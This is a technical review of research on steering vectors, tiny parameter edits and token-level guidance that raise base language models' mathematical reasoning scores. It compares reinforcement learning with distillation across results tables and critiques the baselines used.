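The table compares this with the best fixed vector the researchers tried, which came from a linear classifier. MultiArith is a set of short arithmetic word problems.

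| Base model | GSM8K: unedited | Fixed vector | Optimised | MultiArith: unedited | Fixed vector | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3% | 15.9% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 30.6% | 39.7% | 45.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 16.7% |

Optimisation did better in every row, but on GSM8K the fixed vector provided about three quarters of the gain for Mistral and Gemma. The gains were smaller on other kinds of task. On questions about whether a coin still shows heads after several flips, the edited models scored between 49% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

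The edit lengthened Mistral's average answer on GSM8K from 16 tokens to 68. One problem is to find the cost of gift bags at $2 each, with 0.75 bags for each of 16 guests. The unedited model answered $12, which is the number of bags. The edited model wrote out both multiplications and got $24. So the edit seems to work mainly by making the model write out its steps, which a prompt can also do. Wang, Ma and Xu gave the models only the question and the word "Answer", and they report no comparison with a prompt that asks for reasoning or includes solved examples.

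The text stayed fairly fluent. When the researchers raised the classifier's target from 0.5 to 0.99, Mistral's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 18.5%, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds the text, rose only from 5.32 to 5.65. It is less clear whether the distance penalty explains this. A larger λ keeps states closer to the original, so it should preserve fluency, but the researchers report that language quality fell as λ grew. Leaving accepted states unchanged and stopping at the target may matter more. The search is also slow, adding about 0.33 seconds per token to the usual 0.04.

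### Vectors that make the model more certain

Kang, Shi and Chen, in *Model Whisper*, use no examples of reasoning at all. They place 20 adjustable vectors in front of the question, where the model would normally receive the vectors for ordinary tokens. The model then answers the test questions, and the program adjusts the vectors to lower the average *entropy* of the next-token predictions:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

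where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. The method needs no correct answers, but it does fit the vectors to the questions of the exam on which it then reports scores.

These vectors sit in the input, yet their effect resembles that of a steering vector. Leaving aside token positions, a single added vector changes the first layer's attention output for a token from t to

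t′ = (1 − a)t + ab

where b depends only on the added vector and a is the share of attention that the token gives to it. Every token therefore moves towards the same b, by an amount that varies from token to token.

| Model and test | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 39.4% | 68.4% | 29.0 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 74.4% | 23.4 | 46% |
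| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 42.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 10.0 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 28.8% | 31.8% | 3.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 50.6% | 49.4% | −1.2 | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking), MATH-500 | 51.8% | 60.2% | 8.4 | 16% |

The relative gains can mislead. The 75% gain on AIME is three more correct answers out of 30, while the 46% gain on MATH-500 is 117 more out of 500. Even the large gains depend on a low starting score. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% on MATH-500 from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving it only the question. From that baseline, the vectors would add about five percentage points.

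The thinking model's result has a similar problem. Before the edit, Qwen3-4B scored 51.8% on MATH-500 but 56.7% on AIME, a much harder test. It had 20,480 tokens per answer on AIME and only 3,072 on MATH-500, so many of its MATH-500 answers were probably cut off. Vectors that made the model more decisive could have raised its score by shortening its answers.

Two further experiments suggest that the vectors encode a general way of answering. When the researchers fitted separate vectors to each MATH-500 question, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 4.0 points, compared with 29.0 when all questions shared one set of vectors. Vectors fitted on MATH-500 also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AMC score to 62.5%, almost as high as with vectors fitted on AMC itself. If the vectors had mostly stored details of particular questions, one would expect separate vectors to produce a larger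 gain than shared ones, and vectors fitted on MATH-500 to help little on AMC.

Kang and colleagues list the Llama model among their base models, but it is an instruct model. The vectors raised its average over four mathematics tests by only 0.4 points, compared with 17.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Lowering entropy by training all the weights did no better, with gains of 0.2 points for Llama and 14.1 for Qwen. The failure on Llama therefore doesn't seem to come from having too few adjustable numbers. It could come from using entropy as the score, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer. With a high learning rate, Llama's entropy collapsed within the first few steps and the model stopped learning anything useful.

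### Vectors trained by reward

Rewarding correct answers avoids this problem, at the price of needing an answer key. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, first released in May 2025, Sinii and colleagues add one trainable vector at the end of every layer, the same for every token. For each problem x, the model writes N solutions. A solution y earns a reward r of 1 if it gives the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem to get the *advantage* a, then changes the vectors s in the direction

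∇J = E[a(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

where E is the average over problems and solutions, π(y | x) is the probability that the model with its current vectors writes y, and the gradients are with respect to s. If one of four solutions is correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25, so the update makes the first more likely and the rest less likely.

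The researchers compared these vectors with the same reinforcement learning applied to all the weights, and with *LoRA*. LoRA keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. This addition's contribution varies with the current token, whereas the vector's is constant. In the table, each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, and each score is an average over eight attempts per problem.

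| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
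| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain from full training in every row, although the near-zero starting scores inflate some of these percentages. They fell clearly short of full training for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the Llama base model, scoring five to seven points lower on both datasets. LoRA closed most of this gap for Qwen and less of it for Llama. Sinii and colleagues suggest the vectors fall behind because they add the same thing at every token.

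On Qwen2.5-1.5B, unusually, the vectors beat full training on MATH by 6.9 points. Training all the weights can in principle do almost anything that training the vectors can, so the full run probably had poor settings, and the researchers acknowledge that they tried a narrow range. Venhoff and colleagues report 58.6% on MATH-500 for another RL-trained version of this model. A claim that vectors match full training is weaker if the full training was poorly tuned.

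The best evidence for hidden ability comes from training on one dataset and testing on the other. Vectors trained on the grade-school problems in GSM8K brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 48.7% on the competition problems in MATH, close to the 51.4% it reached after training on MATH itself. For the Llama base model, the two figures were 22.8% and 22.1%. Grade-school arithmetic doesn't teach competition algebra, so most of the mathematics the models used on MATH must have come from outside this training. The training may have taught them to finish their solutions and box the answer, and perhaps to work more carefully.

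### Whether so few numbers can hold a new skill

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 1,536 entries, so this training fitted 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 numbers. The model has about 1.5 billion weights, roughly 35,000 times as many. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the model's size. Their small size does not by itself prove that the vectors select an old skill rather than add a new one.

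The count alone does not support that conclusion. At 16 bits each, 43,008 numbers take up about 86,000 bytes, enough for about 86,000 characters of plain text. A program for long division needs a few hundred characters. The vectors could therefore hold a good deal of new content, if the network can use it.

Sinii and colleagues avoid this difficulty by adopting a "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. If so, their table is direct evidence that the skill was already there, but adopting this premise already assumes most of that conclusion. In the abstract of *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, published in November 2025, they make the narrower claim that their results lower the number of parameters known to be enough for this kind of reasoning.

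The assumption that a vector only amplifies what the model already has would be reasonable if the vector went straight to the output, where it would make some tokens more likely and others less. But most of the vectors pass through later, nonlinear layers, where adding a constant can change which function a neuron computes. For example, a neuron that takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and switches on when x + y exceeds 1.5 computes "x and y". If an edit adds 0.5 to each input, the neuron switches on when the original x + y exceeds 0.5, so it computes "x or y". The neuron's weights have not changed and the edit is the same for every input, but it would be strange to say that the edit amplified an "or" that was already there.

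Williams and Ryoo (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, prove that training only the biases, the constants added inside each neuron, can make a network with fixed random weights approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Random weights contain no skill, so all of such a network's skill comes from the trained biases. In language models too, later layers transform a constant shift. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), the shift from an early vector ends up nearly at right angles to the vectors that training finds for later layers.

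The theorem does not show that this happened in Qwen or Llama. It requires a network that is large enough for the function in question, and it sets every neuron's constant separately. A steering vector has far fewer entries than a layer has neurons, so it shifts all the neurons' constants together. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable constants exist, and reward training might never find them. Still, it shows that researchers can't conclude that a model used only an old skill just because training changed only a vector. They need evidence about how much information the training added, and smaller edits give a better idea of this.

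### How small a change is enough

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters almost to the minimum. Their method changes weights rather than hidden states. It takes the main directions of each weight matrix and recombines them in fixed random ways. Training sets only how much of each recombination to add, and many layers can share the same few trained values.

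Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a general method for solving word problems unless almost all of it is already in the network. This is much stronger evidence than the count of 43,008, but it comes from an instruct model, which could have learned the method after pretraining.

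The result also depends on the kind of training. Fitting 13 numbers to imitate written solutions brought the model only to 83%. Morris and colleagues explain that a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, about whether the attempt was correct. A written solution also contains wording and other details irrelevant to correctness, and training on it uses the few numbers to fit those details too.

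Imitation can work with a somewhat larger budget. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained the smallest standard form of LoRA on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. For each weight matrix W, it changes the output from Wx to

Wx + b(a · x)

where a and b are trained vectors. The product a · x measures how much of one direction the input x contains, and the adapter adds b in that proportion. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on the token.

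The adapters contained less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They raised its AIME 2024 score from 23.3% to 50.0% and its MATH-500 score from 83.4% to 91.0%. Training all the weights on the same texts raised the scores to 60.0% and 92.2%. Across these tests and GPQA Diamond, the adapters achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full training. But they still had several million parameters, and the training texts came from a stronger model, so they could have added a good deal that the model didn't already have. Ward and colleagues got inconclusive results when they used the learned directions as ordinary steering vectors. The directions had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, and then the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack.

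One can improve a model without calculating a direction. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a model, added small random numbers to every weight in each copy, and tested each on 200 training problems. They kept the best 50 copies and let them vote on each test question. In Qwen2.5-Instruct models, the share of random changes that did not lower GSM8K accuracy rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. The method also improved a base model, OLMo-3-7B. In networks without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero.

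These experiments show why the number of changed parameters is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. A random change alters billions of numbers, but choosing one of 3,000 such changes takes less than 12 bits of information, and choosing a set of 50 takes about 360 bits. A steering vector can store far more information than that, even though it alters far fewer numbers.

If many random changes improve a large model's score, an optimiser that finds a small helpful edit has not necessarily found anything specific to reasoning. Gan and Isola broke down the gain on GSM8K from voting among 50 randomly changed copies of a three-billion-parameter instruct model. For 19.0% of the questions, the original model had already found the right answer but written it in a form that the strict grader rejected. For another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the new one was right. Voting probably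 produced some of these corrections, since it also helps unchanged models. Gan and Isola leave open how far random changes could take a model beyond its original abilities.

Fitted vectors can still show how much the result depends on the fixed weights. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same MATH problems with the same kind of reward. Llama's vectors had three times as many numbers, but Llama reached 22.1% and Qwen 51.4%. Llama also scored lower when all the weights were trained, with 27.4% compared with Qwen's 44.5%. Neither the training problems nor the size of the edit can explain why the smaller model did better, so most of the difference probably comes from what the two models learned in pretraining.

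## Choosing when to apply an edit, with a thinking model as guide

The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reward are the same at every token, whether the model is copying a number or choosing an approach to a problem. Perhaps a base model can already carry out the steps of good reasoning, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, and mainly fails to take them at the right time. Venhoff and colleagues make this claim in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. If they are right, a base model should solve many more problems when something else determines when to take each step.

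### A signal that the base model does not act on

One reason to take the idea seriously comes from backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these answers. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 hidden states over the tokens 8 to 13 places before a marked point, usually the start of the preceding sentence, then subtracted the average over the answers in general.

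The vector computed from the base model made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random 4,096-dimensional vectors would nearly always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues found that the layer-10 vector from the base model did not produce more "wait" simply by pointing towards that word at the output. Vectors taken from sentences of deduction or problem set-up had much weaker effects. Random noise raised the rate of "wait" noticeably, but by less than the backtracking vector.

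Detecting that an argument is about to change course would help a network predict the next words. Distillation seems to have taught the model to respond in a new way to a signal of this kind. This is evidence that a representation was reused, but not that reasoning was elicited from the base model, because the edit changed only the behavior of the distilled model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

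The evidence for reuse also has limits. Some similarity between the vectors was to be expected, because both models processed the same answers and one began as a copy of the other. The direction was also active at many tokens unrelated to backtracking and sometimes inactive when the model did backtrack, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several triggers. They studied only one pair of models. The failure in the base model also doesn't prove that no edit could work there, since a fitted vector might succeed where an averaged one fails.

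### Fitting one vector to each kind of step

Venhoff and colleagues fit vectors in the base model itself. They first sort a thinking model's sentences into categories. They took 430,122 sentences from its answers to 12,102 MMLU-Pro questions, averaged the hidden states within each sentence, and trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. These autoencoders have at most 15 features, rather than the thousands that others have, so that each feature can serve as a category. OpenAI's o4-mini named the categories from example sentences. For one RL-trained model, they included "Listing Given Data" and "Stepwise Analysis".

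The categories are fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder with different random starting points, about 93% of its features reappeared. It is less clear that the categories are kinds of reasoning. A person labelled one model's 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's names, and the two sets of labels matched fully on eight categories and partly on six. The person's labels tended to describe subject matter, for example "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini had written "Applying Known Formulas". One category for the smallest model, "Legal Findings and Conclusions", also seems to describe subject matter.

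The thinking model then writes solutions to 9,794 training questions, none of them from MATH-500. The base model reads each solution, and at every position the program compares the base model's most likely next token with the one the thinking model wrote. Where they differ, the thinking model's hidden state determines the category c. Training adjusts a vector v_c for each category to lower

−log p(y | h + α(h, c) · v_c)

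where y is the thinking model's token, h is the base model's hidden state at the chosen layer, and p is the probability that the base model gives to y after the edit. The strength α is never negative. A small network, trained together with the vectors, computes it from h and c.

Suppose the thinking model produced "Wait" where the base model's most likely token was "So" and "Wait" had a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the vector raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. The same vector also applies to hundreds of other disagreements in the same category, and in some of them the right token is a digit or a bracket. It can lower the loss in all of them only if the base model responds to the same vector with different tokens in different contexts. This is the best argument that the vectors use an ability the base model already has.

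On a test question, the guided model works like this:

1. Both models read the question and everything written so far.
2. If they agree on the most likely next token, the base model continues without an edit.
3. If they disagree, the thinking model's hidden state selects a category, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model's state at the strength the small network sets.
4. The base model produces a token from the changed state, and both models read on from there.

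The thinking model therefore writes nothing itself, but it chooses every place and every category.

### How much of the gap closes

One of the pairs is Qwen2.5-7B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which another group trained directly from it with RL. On MATH-500, the base model scored 63.9%, the guided model 75.7% and the RL-trained model 87.6%. Guidance therefore recovered 11.8 of the 23.7 points between the base and RL-trained models, or about 50%. The guided model solved 59 more problems than the base model and about as many fewer than the RL-trained model. The program applied edits at an average of 5.9% of the tokens.

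Over four pairs of this kind, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the guided models recovered roughly 76% of the gap. On MATH-500, recovery was above 80% for the two smallest models but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. The program edited 5% to 12% of the tokens on this test, depending on the pair.

These figures depend on how the base model was prompted. It received only the question and a marker for the answer, while the thinking model was also asked to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors and not from the wording, but the gain therefore includes whatever an ordinary prompt would have added. Zhao and colleagues, who forced "wait" into base models, measured 69.2% for the unedited Qwen2.5-7B on the same test. From that baseline, the guided model would recover 6.5 of 18.4 points, or about 35%. This is only a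 rough estimate of the prompt's effect, because the two groups used different grading and settings.

In four pairs with distilled thinking models, the guided models recovered only 11% of the gap, although the program edited more tokens, from 12% to 23% on MATH-500. The training loss for their vectors also stayed far higher. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones.

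### What the first version reported

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, made a broader claim. It did not include the four RL-trained pairs above, and its best result came from QwQ-32B, a thinking model whose training combined imitation and reinforcement learning. These were its scores on MATH-500:

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Guided | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
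| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled from R1 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled from R1 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled from R1 | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled from R1 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

Venhoff and colleagues took the 91% as compelling evidence that the base model already had the reasoning behaviours, and suggested that distillation, too, may mostly teach a model when to use them. The later version of the paper drops that suggestion. The change came partly from new data and partly from a new method. Both versions include the same four distilled pairs, but their average on MATH-500 was 34% in the first version and 11% in the later one.

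The most important difference between the two methods is how they set the strength of an edit. In the first version, the program tried several strengths and several stretches of preceding tokens at each edit, then kept the resulting token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. Some of the recovery could therefore have come from the thinking model's selection of tokens. In the later version, the small network sets the strength from the base model's own state, which rules out that source of recovery.

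The first version also tested what each part of the method contributed, using the QwQ pair. Besides the category vectors, that version used one general vector, trained on random stretches of the thinking model's reasoning. With the general vector alone, the base model's score rose from 63.4% to 76.8%. Adding category vectors chosen at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the trained category vectors with random directions gave 77.2%. The complete method scored 84.4%.

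So about 64% of the improvement came from a vector that, much like the vectors trained by reward, does not distinguish between kinds of steps. Choosing the correct category added 6.6 points, or 33 problems. That gain is hard to attribute to chance, and it supports the idea that the kind of step matters. But in this experiment, only about a third of the improvement supports the title's emphasis on learning *when*.

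### Why distilled models might be harder to imitate

New mechanisms may explain the 11%, but differences between the models compared could also contribute. All four RL-trained models come from one project and use base models from the Qwen2.5 family. The distilled pairs include a Llama model and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-32B is the only base model in both groups.

The training texts may also have been a poor fit for distilled models. The researchers limited each solution to 2,048 tokens, and models distilled from R1 often write much more than that, so the vectors were probably trained mostly on the beginnings of answers. Consistent with this, 82% of the edits to the distilled 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 belonged to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers" (remarks on one's own thinking). If the guide can select little besides these two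 categories, the edits will not recover much, whatever the base model can do.

Another possibility is that imitation changes more of the text. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of several further-trained versions. One reinforcement-learning recipe left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions, and a less restrictive recipe did so at more than 83%. Training the model to imitate written solutions changed them at many more positions, throughout the answer. At most 15 vectors would then have to reproduce far more differences, and they could fail even if all the differences were stylistic.

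Distillation doesn't always add something new either. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), researchers tried to teach Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a reasoning style without teaching it any new mathematics. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up when given many attempts per problem, as it does with RL-trained models. The version that DeepSeek distilled from 800,000 of R1's responses stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. The researchers conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge. If so, the difference between reinforcement learning and distillation partly reflects what the training texts contain.

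*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a small number of distilled examples improved a base model more than reinforcement learning did. The distilled model also tried several approaches and commented on its own progress more often. A few examples seem unlikely to create entirely new mechanisms. *ReJump* (2025), which maps the steps of a solution and the jumps between them, found that distilled models usually organise their reasoning more like their teacher than like their base model. Their individual solution attempts succeeded less often than the base model's, but they scored higher overall because they made more attempts and varied them more. Learning to persist after a failed attempt seems closer to learning when to do something than learning how to do it.

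### What copying the guide's tokens would do

The guide reads every test question and can solve most of them itself, so its choices might pass on parts of the solution. In one example from Venhoff and colleagues, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unedited Qwen2.5-32B gets it wrong. The guided model first arrives at 1, writes that this seems too low, and then, without deriving them, tries the values a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which give the correct answer, 17. The finished text doesn't show whether the base model recalled this well-known polynomial from pretraining or a few well-placed edits led it there.

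A useful comparison would leave out the vectors and insert the thinking model's token wherever the two models disagree. If both models always take their most likely token, this reproduces the thinking model's answer token for token and recovers 100% of the gap, because the base model's token stays only where it matches the thinking model's.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran this procedure on MATH-500 with four pairs of base and RL-trained models. The procedure guarantees an exact match in accuracy, though they present the match as evidence that a few token choices cause the whole gain. The informative result is that the models disagree at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. For Qwen2.5-7B and its Open-Reasoner-Zero version, copying tokens at about 4% of positions closes the whole gap, while the category vectors closed half of it with edits at 5.9%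 of positions.

A high recovery from few edits is weak evidence about where the reasoning comes from, because many tokens in a solution are easy to predict from the preceding ones, which the guide has helped to shape. It does show that the base model can continue a good solution correctly most of the time, since the predictions of a model that had learned no mathematics would differ from the guide's much more often.

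Venhoff and colleagues argue from sparsity that so few vectors and edits carry too little information to dictate answers. Whether this holds depends on how much information is needed. A category carries less than a token, but the token ranks that Akgül and colleagues report suggest that little is enough. Where the models disagreed, the RL-trained model's token ranked between 2.14 and 2.39 on average in the base model's list, depending on the pair of models. A disagreement rules out rank 1, so an average of 2.39 means that the token was the base model's second choice at least 61% of the time. For the pair with an average of 2.14, the figure is at least 86%.

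Marking a place as one where the first choice is wrong therefore nearly identifies the right token. The sparsity argument is based on the number of vectors and leaves out the information the guide provides by choosing the places. When Akgül and colleagues inserted a random token from the base model's top 20 at the same places, accuracy was no better than without any change, so the place alone is not enough. But a random choice among 20 is seldom the second-ranked token. Always inserting that token would be a harder baseline for the vectors to beat, and so would copying tokens under the same prompt and settings. If the vectors came close to copying and beat the second choice, the case that they activate real mechanisms in the base model would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if a classifier could pick the place and the category from the base model's hidden states alone, with no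 thinking model processing the question.

Meng and colleagues ran the copying test with sampled tokens and swapped tokens in both directions. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, changing an average of 38 tokens per answer to the RL-trained model's choices raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, matching the RL-trained model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the RL-trained model's answers lowered accuracy back to about 8%. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps in both directions, so no single decision explains the gain. Matching a model trained with a stronger recipe, which scored 45%, took 280 changed tokens per answer.

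Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, which makes it harder to describe the swaps as decisions to start a particular kind of reasoning step. It also suggests that a solution's path can depend on wording differences with no obvious mathematical meaning.

### The choices that reinforcement learning adds

In the October 2026 study *What RL Brings to Reasoning: A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make*, which also tested power sampling, Zhang and colleagues generated answers using both Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL-trained version. Wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, the program inserted the RL-trained model's token. Everywhere else, it sampled from the base model at temperature 0.6. The answers could therefore differ from the RL-trained model's, but they had to stay fairly close, because the two models had the same most likely token at every position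 where the program sampled.

The table gives results on 120 AIME problems with 16 attempts each.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Answer begins with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL-trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
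| RL-trained model, for comparison | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. It recovered 107% of the gain on MATH-500, and pairs built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B recovered 89% and 87%. The replacements nearly doubled the length of the AIME answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

All these answers began with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word. That word alone accounts for 35% of the gain. The later replacements add another 5.2 points. The third row shows that most of this depends on using the RL-trained model's choice, and little comes from taking a definite choice instead of sampling.

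The edits affect a small share of tokens, but the number per answer can still be large. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the unchanged base model had failed on all 16 attempts. These answers contained 9,099 replacements that altered the text, or about 240 per answer. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or reflective markers such as "Wait".

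Some of the rare markers look important. In one answer, the model has just added 404 and 405 to get 809. The program replaces the next token with "Wait", and the base model then considers whether it has counted anything twice. Yet rules that inserted such words without using the RL-trained model reduced accuracy. One rule inserted "Wait" when the base model began a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Another inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. Accuracy was then 6.3%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the RL-trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer.

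The base model already carries a good deal of information about where the RL-trained model would differ, even though the evidence above seems to favour the view that timing is what it lacks. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where reinforcement learning had changed the next-token probabilities most, and trained a classifier to find them from measures of the base model alone, chiefly how confident it was. When the classifier was set to catch 90% of these positions, between 54% and 62% of its picks were correct, depending on the exam year. Akgül and colleagues likewise used the base model's uncertainty, inserting the RL-trained model's token wherever the base model was sufficiently uncertain. This matched the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly for one 7-billion-parameter pair, and gave part or nearly all of the gain for the others.

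The base model's uncertainty is an incomplete guide to where to edit. Meng and colleagues found that the stronger of their recipes also changed predictions the base model had been confident about. Still, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hard part is choosing the right token once the place is known. This conflicts with the claim about "when" less than it appears to, because preferring "Wait" to "So" at a given position is both a choice of token and a decision to check the result now. But many replacements only change the wording, and timing describes those poorly.

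The replacement method also bears on whether reinforcement learning adds solutions that the base model lacks. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the base and RL-trained models each solved about 61.5%. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, also solved only 61.5%. The RL-trained model's choices therefore seem more useful within the base model's more varied answers than its own pass@256 suggests. The method's advantage over the base model is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points, and each attempt requires running both models. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the base model could not have reached the extra solutions.

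They propose a more direct test of the claim about timing. The program would keep only the reflective replacements, such as "Wait", at the places the RL-trained model chooses. They would compare this with a rule that inserts the same words equally often at other places, so any difference in accuracy would come from the timing.

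## How far the opening words of an answer explain the gains

Zhang and colleagues found that starting a base model's answers with the word "Alright" produced 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Without that word, the model often started calculating immediately or continued the chat template. If an edit mainly changes how an answer begins, a program could get the same result by inserting the first word or two, without changing any hidden states.

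### One trained vector at a time

Sinii and colleagues looked for this effect in the vectors they had trained by reward. Those vectors were at every layer at once, which made it hard to tell what each one did. For *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, they trained one vector at one layer, kept the rest of the model unchanged, and repeated this for each layer. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with sampling at temperature 1.

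| What training changed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Last-layer vector | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Second-to-last-layer vector | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Best single vector (layer 16 in Qwen, 9 in Llama) | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

In Qwen, the last-layer vector alone gives about half of the gain from full training. Its effect is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final hidden state by a list of numbers that belongs to that token. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state raises a given token's score by a fixed amount b at every position, leaving aside a rescaling step before the output. If no other score changed, the token's probability would go from p to

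p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

If the vector raises a token's log-odds by b = 3, a token with a 10% probability rises to 69%, while one with a 0.01% probability rises only to 0.2%. The vector can therefore change the text only where a token it favours was already plausible.

In Qwen, the token most closely aligned with the last-layer vector was "To". The vector raised its probability mainly at the first position of the answer, where it can begin a sentence such as "To solve this problem". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. This increase is a little over a third of the gain from full training, close to the share that Zhang and colleagues measured for "Alright" in another model.

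Always picking the most likely token, without adding a word, also raises the untrained Qwen model's score by 10.5 points, from 14.3% to 24.8%. Starting the answer with "To" adds another 10 to 11 points, bringing the score to about 35%. The fully trained model scores 46.0% under the same decoding.

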